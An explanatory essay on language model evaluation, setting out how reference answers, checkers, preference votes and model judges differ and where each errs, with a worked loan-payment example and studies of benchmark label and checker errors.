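# Verifiable answers and judgements of taste in language model evaluation: what each can claim

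## Two ways of scoring a language model

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to write prose, answer questions and produce working code. Evaluators give it tasks and score its outputs. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model before release, and companies and governments that buy or regulate models use them too. Evaluators score outputs in two ways. They can compare an output with an answer that somebody worked out without the model, or they can ask people or a second model which of two outputs is better.

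An evaluator can score a single task both ways. Suppose two models are each asked for a web page that calculates the monthly repayment on a loan from the amount, yearly interest rate and term a visitor enters. For 200,000 borrowed at 5% a year over 30 years, with interest charged monthly at a twelfth of the yearly rate, the payment is 1,073.64 a month. Anyone can check that figure with the standard formula or by working through the loan month by month in a spreadsheet. No calculation can settle whether the page looks good. One visitor may like a bare form with a large number under it, while another wants sliders and a chart of the shrinking balance.

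Researchers score generated websites both ways. *WebViSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving the design of sites that models build, tests the sites' interfaces with 647 test cases. Separately, it has people choose between pairs of sites without knowing which version came from the new method.

### Answers fixed in advance

The figure 1,073.64 is a *reference answer*, the answer that counts as correct for a test item. The evaluator sets it without looking at the output being scored. A page that displays 1,073.64 whatever the visitor types would pass a test with only that answer, so the evaluator writes a *reference implementation*, a program that follows the task's specification and computes the right payment for any amount, rate and term. The test items should include a rate of zero, where the standard formula divides zero by zero but the correct payment is 200,000 divided by 360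 months, or 555.56.

A *checker* is the procedure that compares an output with the reference answer or requirement and returns pass or fail. For the loan page, it might be a script that opens the page in a browser, fills in the three boxes, presses the button and reads the result. Checkers sometimes fail a correct output, which is a *false rejection*, or pass an incorrect one, which is a *false acceptance*. A script that looks for the characters 1073.64 would falsely reject a correct page that prints 1,073.64, with a comma. A script that instead searches the page's source code for the right formula would falsely accept a page whose button doesn't run that formula.

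Both hazards are familiar in web testing. In *WebCraftBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring procedure) for generated web applications, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out that checking only the code can give credit for features that users can't reach because a button on the entry page is broken. If an AI program instead clicks through the page and reports that a feature is missing, the page may lack the feature, or the program may have failed to find it.

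A reference answer can be a number or a label, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that each run part of the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. In mathematics, the evaluator can state a theorem in a formal language such as Lean and ask for a proof, which a program then checks step by step. Tests and proof checkers don't prescribe how to solve the problem, so many loan pages with completely different layouts and code can pass the same tests.

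A model may also answer correctly because the item was in its training data. A loan of 200,000 at 5% over 30 years is the sort of round example a tutorial would use, and a model trained on that tutorial might produce 1,073.64 from memory. *Leakage*, also called contamination, occurs when test items or their solutions reach a model's training data. The usual defence is a *held-out test*, which uses items or checks that neither the model nor its developers have seen. A loan of 183,450 at 4.35% over 22 years would work if the evaluator kept it private.

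### Choices between outputs

The evaluator scores the look of the page by showing somebody the two models' pages side by side and asking which is better. That choice is a *preference vote*. A *taste-based judgement* is a verdict on style, design or overall quality that rests on what the judge likes rather than on a stated test. Many preference votes are taste-based judgements, but not all, because a voter may well try the calculator, notice a wrong figure and vote on that.

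In practice, a vote often mixes the two. On the website Code Arena, people compare applications that models have built. *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the announcement of the site by its operator, LMArena, lists functionality, usability and fidelity to the request among the things voters assess, along with design, taste and aesthetics. A given voter may not check all of them. *Text Arena (Coding)*, a description of LMArena's coding votes by the research group Epoch AI, says that voters also see applications that contain errors. An attractive loan calculator that shows the wrong repayment can therefore win the vote of someone who never tests it.

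The judge can be almost anyone. Often it is the model's own developer, who forms an impression from a few dozen outputs. It can also be a crowd of volunteers, in which case the organiser usually hides the models' names from them. According to the *FAQ* of Arena (formerly LMArena), only votes cast before the names appear count towards its rankings. Or the judge can be a panel of experts, such as interface designers and a mortgage adviser. Experts often score outputs with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each. A rubric might give two points if the page labels the term in years and three if the payment is easy to read on a phone.

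The judge can also be a language model that grades or compares outputs, called a *model judge*. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which the researcher writes the rubric into the judge's instructions and the judge returns a number on a scale or a yes or no.

Some judges are more severe than others, and the same judge's severity may vary from day to day. An organiser can measure this with a *known-good control*, an output already accepted as good and placed unmarked among the others. For the loan task, the control could be a calculator page that a bank's customers have used without trouble for years. If a judge gives that page four out of ten, the judge's severity explains at least part of any low marks they gave the models' pages.

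A rubric can make a judgement more like a check, depending on its wording. The judge has a good deal to decide if the criterion is "easy to read on a phone", but almost nothing if it is "shows the payment to two decimal places". Even appearance can be scored against a reference if the client supplies a design. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026) uses a benchmark, Vision2Web, in which a model judge compares screenshots of the finished site with the prototype, part by part, while test cases written by experts decide the score for function. The judge assesses how closely the site follows the prototype, which is a narrower question than whether the site is attractive. The distinction between the two ways of scoring therefore usually applies to individual criteria within a task, and seldom to whole tasks.

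### From question sets to votes to agents

For some years evaluators relied mostly on fixed question sets. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* lists the standard ones as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). It describes how trust in them declined as models trained on web pages containing the questions and developers tuned their models to do well on them. Chat assistants were also difficult to evaluate this way, because people ask them open-ended questions and it is very hard to write a program that scores the replies. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave this as their reason for a site where visitors chat with two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one. A rating system borrowed from chess turns the votes into a ranking. Models have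 since begun to work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and much of the scoring has returned to tests. In SWE-bench agents repair faults in real software, in OSWorld they operate a desktop computer, and in both a fixed rule decides whether the job is done. Crowd voting has continued too, and Code Arena now applies it to what agents build.

### Validity and reliability

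*Validity* is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. *Reliability* is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. A procedure can be high in one and low in the other.

If a hundred judges all prefer the loan page with more text, without quite noticing that they do, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier judgements when asked again a month later. But their ranking will measure length rather than quality, and a model can win by padding its page with irrelevant text. Adding a hundred more judges with the same bias would make the ranking more stable without correcting the error.

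*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of model judges, treats a judge's agreement with itself on repeated items as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge that returns the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Baltes and colleagues observe that using several human judges, model judges and other sources of data can raise confidence in a finding, but does not prove that any one judge is valid.

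Automatic checkers are open to the same fault. A script that tries only one loan gives the same page the same verdict every time, so it will always pass a page that works for that loan and no other. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which deals with tests of agents, notes that repeatability is hardly in question for a fixed rule like this. The question to ask is whether the rule measures the ability that people take the score to represent.

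In the reverse case, the evaluator picks three visitors at random, sits them in front of the page, and records how many find their own repayment within a minute. This measures something a lender wants to know, but any single result is close to useless. If 70% of all visitors can do it, all three will succeed in about a third of such trials, and at most one will succeed in about a fifth. Averaging over a few hundred visitors would remove most of this noise, but averaging over more judges who reward length would leave their shared bias unchanged.

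Engineers also use "reliability" to describe the AI system itself, as in the phrase "AI agent reliability" in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model that builds a correct loan page on one request and a broken one on the next is unreliable in this sense, even if the measurement of its performance is perfectly reliable.

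### Four claims people draw from a score

Whether a score is valid depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, so the second conclusion needs much more support from elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the point in logical form. A score together with certain assumptions implies a conclusion, and if one of the assumptions fails, the conclusion may no longer hold.

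If an evaluator sets a model 50 small web tasks, including the loan page, and the model's pages pass on 41, the most modest claim is that the model solved 82% of these tasks. This claim requires correct reference answers and a checker that makes few false rejections and false acceptances, and it doesn't extend to any other task. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 calls this figure benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the share the model would get right across the wider population of similar questions. To infer generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy, the evaluator has to assume that the 50 tasks are a fair sample of that population, that the model had no access to them beforehand, and that there are enough of them. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 71% to 93% on the usual approximation.

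People also use scores to rank two models. If a second model passes on 38 of the 50 tasks, the gap of three could easily be luck, so ranking the models requires evidence that the difference is larger than the noise. It also requires a measurement that is valid for both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about tests that try to provoke harmful output, argues that using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee this. Suppose the second model writes figures in the continental style, as 1.073,64, and the checker accepts only the English style. The checker will mark that model down for punctuation even though it applies the same rules to both. Preference votes produce a ranking directly, but that ranking reflects those voters and the requests they happened to make.

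A claim of general ability, such as that the model is good at programming or reasoning, goes further. Nobody can observe such an ability directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break the inference from score to ability into parts, using GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A problem with any part can weaken the support for the claim. The word problems may cover too little of mathematics, or a model may reason correctly but lose the mark because of its answer's format.

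Support for such a claim has to come largely from outside the test. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks and points out that the analysis requires the scores of many models on many benchmarks. One model's score of 41 out of 50 is therefore not enough, however good the 50 tasks are.

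A claim that something is useful or appealing to people needs evidence from people. Votes are enough to show appeal, provided the voters resemble the people who will use the page. Showing usefulness takes more, such as watching borrowers work out what they can afford and checking whether they get it right, because a page can please its visitors and still mislead them. The evaluator also has to show that the test conditions resemble conditions in use.

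All of this takes effort, and it is always tempting to measure something easier. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that deciding to automate scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can readily score. The loan page carries this risk because an evaluator can generate ten thousand repayment figures in a second, but needs an afternoon with a nervous first-time buyer to find out whether that buyer understands the page.

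## Computing the reference answer independently

If an evaluator calculates the loan payment before opening any model's page, nothing on the page can influence the result. A model may support a wrong figure with a fluent derivation and an elegant chart, and the evaluator may like the page, but the correct payment is still 1,073.64. Anyone who doubts that figure can recompute it without relying on the evaluator's judgement.

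NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* provides 58 datasets for testing statistical software, with certified results for standard calculations such as linear regression. For the linear problems, NIST's staff ran simple algorithms with 500 digits of precision so that rounding during the computation could not affect the published values.

Reference answers lose much of this advantage when they come from systems like the one under test. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) cites MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations whose reference labels were derived with language models. An audit with physician oversight later found likely label errors in 27.3% of the test instances.

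### A specification with one answer

The question "What is the monthly payment on 200,000 at 5% over 30 years?" has several defensible answers. The payment is 1,073.64 if the lender charges a twelfth of the yearly rate each month and the borrower pays at the end of the month. It falls to 1,069.19 if the borrower pays at the start of each month. If 5% is the effective yearly rate, meaning that twelve months of interest compound to exactly 5%, the end-of-month payment is 1,060.11. The evaluator has to choose the conventions in a written specification and state them in the task. Otherwise the test rewards a model for guessing them.

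The specification also has to cover rounding. The unrounded payment is about 1,073.6432. A borrower who pays 1,073.64 for 360 months still owes about 2.70 at the end, so a lender might reasonably charge 1,073.65 instead, or add that balance to the last instalment.

### Deriving the answer by two routes

Once the specification is settled, the evaluator derives the answer in two ways that have as little in common as possible. For a loan of P at a monthly rate r over n months, the closed formula gives the payment as P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). A month-by-month simulation can find the same payment without the formula. It starts with a balance of 200,000 and a guessed payment, then adds the interest and subtracts the payment each month. If the balance after 360 months is above zero, the guess was too low, and if it is below zero, the guess was too high. The program adjusts the guess until the final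 balance is zero.

Ideally, different people write the two programs, and the programs share no code. If they shared even a small function, such as one that converts the yearly rate to a monthly one, any mistake in it would affect both programs.

The evaluator then runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results, a method called *differential testing*. The inputs should include several thousand random loans and some edge cases, such as a one-month term, for which the payment is 200,833.33. The formula fails at a rate of zero, but the simulation still works. At rates very close to zero, the formula loses precision because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

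Every disagreement between the two programs needs an explanation. One may have a bug, or the specification may allow both answers. Averaging the results or trusting the better programmer doesn't remove the cause, which may affect other inputs too.

*HumanEval*, a set of 164 programming exercises, came with a model solution for each problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used differential testing to compare these with a new set of solutions, and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999.

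Nusrat's benchmark covers calculations that medical physicists make, such as the radiation dose from a treatment beam. Its programs generate each problem and compute the answer. Nusrat obtained a second set of programs, written from the specification and the printed questions without access to the original solving code, and ran both sets on 60,000 items. The answers agreed to about fifteen significant digits. The work also uncovered five questions that allowed more than one defensible method, and Nusrat rewrote them before finalizing the benchmark.

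Such agreement shows that the code computes what the specification describes. To check whether the specification was right, Nusrat ran the code on worked examples printed in the professional guidance, and it reproduced four treatment-beam examples to within 0.3%. Nusrat could not obtain a published example for six of the ten types of calculation. An evaluator can check the loan calculation in the same way, against a lender's printed repayment table.

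### Properties that every answer must have

Some checks need no reference answer. Doubling the loan must double the payment, a longer term must lower it, and a higher rate must raise it. The payment must also exceed the first month's interest, 833.33 in the example, or the borrower would never repay the loan. Such properties are called invariants. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applies the idea to tax returns, where obtaining a correct answer for every taxpayer would be impractical. Its method compares the software's output for one return with the output for a slightly altered one.

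An invariant can only expose errors that violate it. A program that misreads 5% as the effective yearly rate satisfies every property in the previous paragraph and still returns the wrong payment, 1,060.11. Invariants also need careful wording. The evaluator must double the payment before rounding it, because twice 1,073.64 is 2,147.28, but the correct payment on 400,000 is 2,147.29.

### Units and tolerance

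The evaluator also decides how close an answer has to be. For the loan, a tolerance of one cent is reasonable. A tolerance of 1%, or about 10.74, would accept 1,069.19, the payment for a borrower who pays at the start of each month.

The right tolerance depends on the calculation. According to NIST's *Nonlinear Regression*, good software should match the certified values for its curve-fitting problems to at least four or five digits, except where the certified value is essentially zero. Nusrat found no accepted tolerance for grading hand calculations in medical physics and derived one by experiment. Nusrat changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, recorded how far the answers moved, and took a value that covered 99% of the items. After adding an allowance for rounding, Nusrat chose the narrowest standard band that was wide enough, usually 1%. Nusrat's grader also converts units,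 so it accepts the same dose in a different unit but rejects a number in an incompatible one.

Any tolerance lets some mistakes through. In the hardest beam-calibration problems, Nusrat's grader never detected when an answer left out either of two small correction factors, because omitting one changed the final number by less than the tolerance.

Tiny rounding differences can also make correct programs disagree on yes-or-no outputs. Suppose the loan page must show a warning if the payment exceeds 35% of the visitor's income, and a test item puts the payment exactly at the limit. One correct program might show the warning and another might not. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results from programs that make such comparisons with numbers of limited precision. The evaluator should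 leave these items out or accept either answer.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two programs each give a wrong answer on 10% of items, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong on an item, they give the same answer 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 items, both are right on 8,100 and both are wrong on 100, including 20 where they give the same wrong answer. They therefore agree on 8,120 items. If only those answers are kept as reference answers, about 0.25% of them are wrong, compared with 10% for either program alone.

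Now suppose that both programs make the same error on 3% of items, perhaps because a sentence in the specification misstates the lender's rule. On the other 97%, the programs behave as before.

| Outcome per 10,000 items | No inherited errors | 3% inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 7,857 |
| Same wrong answer | 20 | 319 |
| Different answers, which the evaluator investigates | 1,880 | 1,824 |
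| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.25% | 3.9% |

The inherited errors make wrong answers roughly sixteen times as common among the agreed ones, and they cause almost no extra disagreements to warn the evaluator. More careful programming would not help much, because even if each program's own error rate fell from 10% to 5%, about 3.4% of the agreed answers would still be wrong. A third program written from the same specification would inherit the same errors. The evaluator has to check the specification against the lender's contract or the text of the law.

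Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong answers always coincide. If two judges err at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 10%, this is 1% if the errors are uncorrelated and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

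### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped that having separate teams write programs would be enough to make their errors independent. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. Some supporters also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many cases and assuming that the output was right wherever they agreed. The two-route procedure works the same way.

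*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a twenty-eighth program that they had tested extensively.

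Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked the angle between them but tested for only one of the two angles at which this happens. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people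 to make the same mistake. They did not blame the specification for these faults.

The result is limited as evidence about reference answers because it concerns one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. It also counts cases on which several programs failed, even if they failed in different ways. Each program produced 241 values per case, so two could fail with different outputs, and an evaluator comparing them would still notice the disagreement. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers proponents of N-version programming who disputed the work. Knight and Leveson had never concluded that the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

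Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several vendors, working in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages.

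Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases. The worst group failed on 419 cases, close to the number of joint failures in the whole experiment. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left many of the shared ones.

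### Checks that only look independent

Benchmark makers sometimes check their reference answers in ways that could not have revealed the errors in them. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which a model must apply written rules to a case. They found faults in the scoring code, as well as several errors in the reference answers and the programs that produced them.

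In RuleArena Tax, models calculate how much tax a person owes or will get back. One line of the tax form is tax minus credits, or zero if the result is negative. The program that computes the reference answers leaves out this floor of zero. In one case the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, and the program carries the negative number forward to a refund of $387. With the floor, the person owes $703. Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between the models Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B from 14 accepted cases to 4. Another program in the same release, which analyses individual rules, applies the floor, so comparing the two programs on this line would have exposed the error.

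In OpenExempt, a benchmark about bankruptcy, the model calculates how much of each asset the law protects from creditors. In one case, a married couple in Arizona has a $48,900 car. According to the benchmark's own notes on the law, each spouse can protect $15,000, but the reference program applies the allowance only once and gives $15,000 as the maximum. Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 test records and reproduced every published answer, including those inconsistent with the notes. A rerun like this can detect a corrupted file, but it repeats any mistake in the code.

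A comparison within the benchmark revealed more. In another case, the program reports a maximum of $4,450 for an $8,200 car, yet the whole car is protected under the same rule in the benchmark's final answer. Xiao and Cai found 38 conflicts of this kind in 33 of 100 records. They treat each conflict as evidence that the two figures are inconsistent and do not certify either figure as legally correct.

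DeonticBench supplies a small program with each legal problem, and two errors in a program can cancel out. In one tax case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law grants a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, so it still reaches the correct total of $4,000 and a tax answer that the scorer accepts. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate Bob, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose by $620. Comparing final answers could not have found this fault, but checking each person's exemption separately would have. The fault matters to anyone who reuses the program for other taxpayers or as training material.

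### Reference answers from several models

Computing answers by hand is slow. A faster alternative is to ask several language models and take the majority answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this method, arguing that when models err in unrelated ways, their wrong answers differ, so the correct answer is likely to be the most common. Its mathematical model also includes a limit called the shared-error floor, which is the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect such an error.

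On some material, models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If an evaluator used the majority's answers as the reference, the best model would lose marks for correct answers on at least 6% of the questions, and a weaker model that shared the majority's errors would gain marks.

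Choosing better or more varied models only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true and found that, for some pairs, up to 37% of the statements both models accepted were false. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

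They also devised a check that needs no answer key. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### When the model is better than the reference

Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and all of its recorded failures are due to errors in the reference.

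Nusrat met this problem with the strongest models, four of which scored between 99.3% and 100%. The grader marked nine of their answers wrong. Five contained real errors, but the other four followed a professional report on radiation shielding, which Nusrat read in full only after running the tests. The benchmark departed from the report on one point and did not specify another. The departure came from a rule that Nusrat had added to fix one of the ambiguous questions. The second set of programs could not reveal it, because both sets followed the same specification, which spelled out each formula, and Nusrat had used an AI coding assistant to write the specification and both sets. In two of the four cases, though, the model was not clearly right, because the question had stated its own rule and the model used the report's instead.

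Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found the same problem in collections of short programs. Six models reviewed programs that were supposed to be correct and had already passed an audit. Farrag then examined the 135 that at least one model had rejected when asked to explain and fix the fault. Other checks had already found defects in 38 of these, and Farrag found defects in 39 more. For 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had named the defect. In another case, a reference solution meant to check a program had the same defect as the program.

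But the models were often wrong too. In 23 of the 135 programs Farrag found no defect, and in 29 the requirement was ambiguous. A strong model's disagreement with the reference answer is therefore a good reason to recheck an item, as is a disagreement between two reference implementations. The evaluator should settle the disagreement from the specification and its sources, because copying the model's answer into the reference would mean grading the model against its own answer.

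### Requests without a single answer

Some questions have more than one right answer even in mathematics. In NIST's curve-fitting problems, software may return an answer that is better than any nearby solution but not the best overall. NIST advises against counting this as a failure, since the standard methods aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

Many requests to a language model specify far less. A client who wants the loan page to look trustworthy has not described a particular page, and two designers working separately would probably produce different ones. The evaluator can compute the payment the page should display, but not how the page should look.

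An evaluator can sometimes create a single answer by adding a rule, but this changes the task. In RuleArena's airline problems, the model must calculate the total cost of a trip, including baggage fees. In one case the passenger gets a higher weight allowance on two bags, but the instructions don't specify which two. One choice gives a total of $1,019 and another gives $949. The reference program uses the lower total, although the instructions don't require the lowest cost. Adding that requirement would make $949 the intended answer, but the models would have to answer again because they gave their old responses without it.

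## Comparing outputs with the reference and auditing the failures

An evaluator who knows the right payment still needs a checker that recognizes it in a model's output. One output may give $1,073.64, another 1 073,64, and a third "about $1,074 a month". The checker has to accept or reject each one, and every mistake changes the score.

### What each kind of checker gets wrong

An *exact match* checker compares the output with the reference answer character by character. A checker with a *numeric tolerance* extracts a number from the output and accepts it if it is close enough to the reference. For algebra, a *symbolic equivalence* checker uses mathematical software to test whether two expressions are equal. Unit tests check code, and proof checkers check formal proofs. A model judge can also assess whether an answer means the same thing as the reference.

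| Checker | Typical false rejection | Typical false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1,073.64 when the reference is 1073.64 | Rare, if it reads the right part of the output |
| Numeric tolerance | The right amount in another unit or number style | A wrong amount close to the right one |
| Symbolic equivalence | An equal expression that the software can't read or simplify | Two expressions that are equal only under an extra assumption |
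| Unit tests | A correct program that lacks a function name the tests expect | A program that fails only on inputs nobody tested |
| Proof checker | A correct argument, because somebody formalized the theorem as an unprovable statement | A valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one |
| Model judge | A correct answer in an unfamiliar form | A plausible wrong answer |

The table is only a guide. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on what kind of checker it is.

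Checkers that apply fixed rules to a final answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a difficult collection. They wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match by rule. A checker that worked well on older models may therefore give newer ones scores that are too low.

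Checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gave four checker configurations the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation alone caused many of the rejections. One configuration also accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. On the loan page, the same tolerance would allow an error of 0.11 in the monthly payment and almost 39 in the total repaid of about 386,510.

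*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit in which two annotators judged outputs without seeing the checker's results. The audit found both kinds of error. The checker had wrongly accepted two circuit calculations that were one unit off but within its tolerance, and wrongly rejected six surfaces that had the same shape as the reference but were divided differently into triangles or other pieces.

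Too few unit tests tend to let incorrect programs pass. In a classic demonstration from 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which also found faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, introduced EvalPlus, a framework that generates extra tests. The extended suite, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests for the same exercises. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had. Added tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another set of short exercises, an inspection of programs that had passed the original tests but failed an extended set found that only about half were really wrong.

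A proof checker is extremely reliable at checking proofs, so the harder task is getting the statement right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found defects in five benchmarks that use the formal language Lean. Some statements were empty and took no mathematics to prove, while others were impossible to prove. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a subtler case, a statement about the zeros of certain functions whose assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of the statement is worthless. Yet the statement had looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language. Replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder exposes this fault, because a proof that still compiles never depended on the conclusion.

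Model judges handle unusual formats better than fixed rules do, but they can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the competition problems of MATH-500 in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Other model judges mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and one rejected 39.2% of them while accepting 2.0% of wrong ones. A sensible compromise is to run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model judge. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

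### From checker errors to scores

Let p be a model's true accuracy, r the share of its correct outputs that the checker rejects, and a the share of its wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose grading rejects 10% of right answers (r) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (a). A model that is right 95% of the time then scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 85.6%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.2%. Both scores are too low, and the gap is 4.4 points instead of 5, but the better model still ranks first.

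Now suppose the weaker model happens to write its answers in the format the checker expects, so the checker rejects only 2% of its correct answers. The weaker model then scores 88.4% and overtakes the better one. A checker with the same error rate for every model distorts a ranking less than one that makes fewer errors on average but favours one model's style.

False acceptances matter most for weak models because more of their answers are wrong. With the error rates of the MATH-500 model judge, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 78.8%, and a model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 53.7%. This would halve the gap between them, from 50 points to about 25.

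If the evaluator knows r and a, the formula can be turned round:

p = (observed score − a) / (1 − r − a).

Medical researchers have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and gives a confidence interval. The evaluator estimates r and a by having people mark a sample of outputs. If the checker rejected 20 of 200 outputs that people marked correct, r is 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points.

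Rates measured on one model's outputs can give the wrong result when used to correct another model's score. In the example above, correcting the weaker model's 88.4% with the stronger model's rates gives 98.2%, although its true accuracy is 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in practice. On a set of biology questions, the quantity 1 − r − a, which would be 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, with the same judge. Using shared rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one. The correction also divides by this quantity, so when it is small, a slight error in either rate has a large effect on the corrected score.

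### Faults in published checkers

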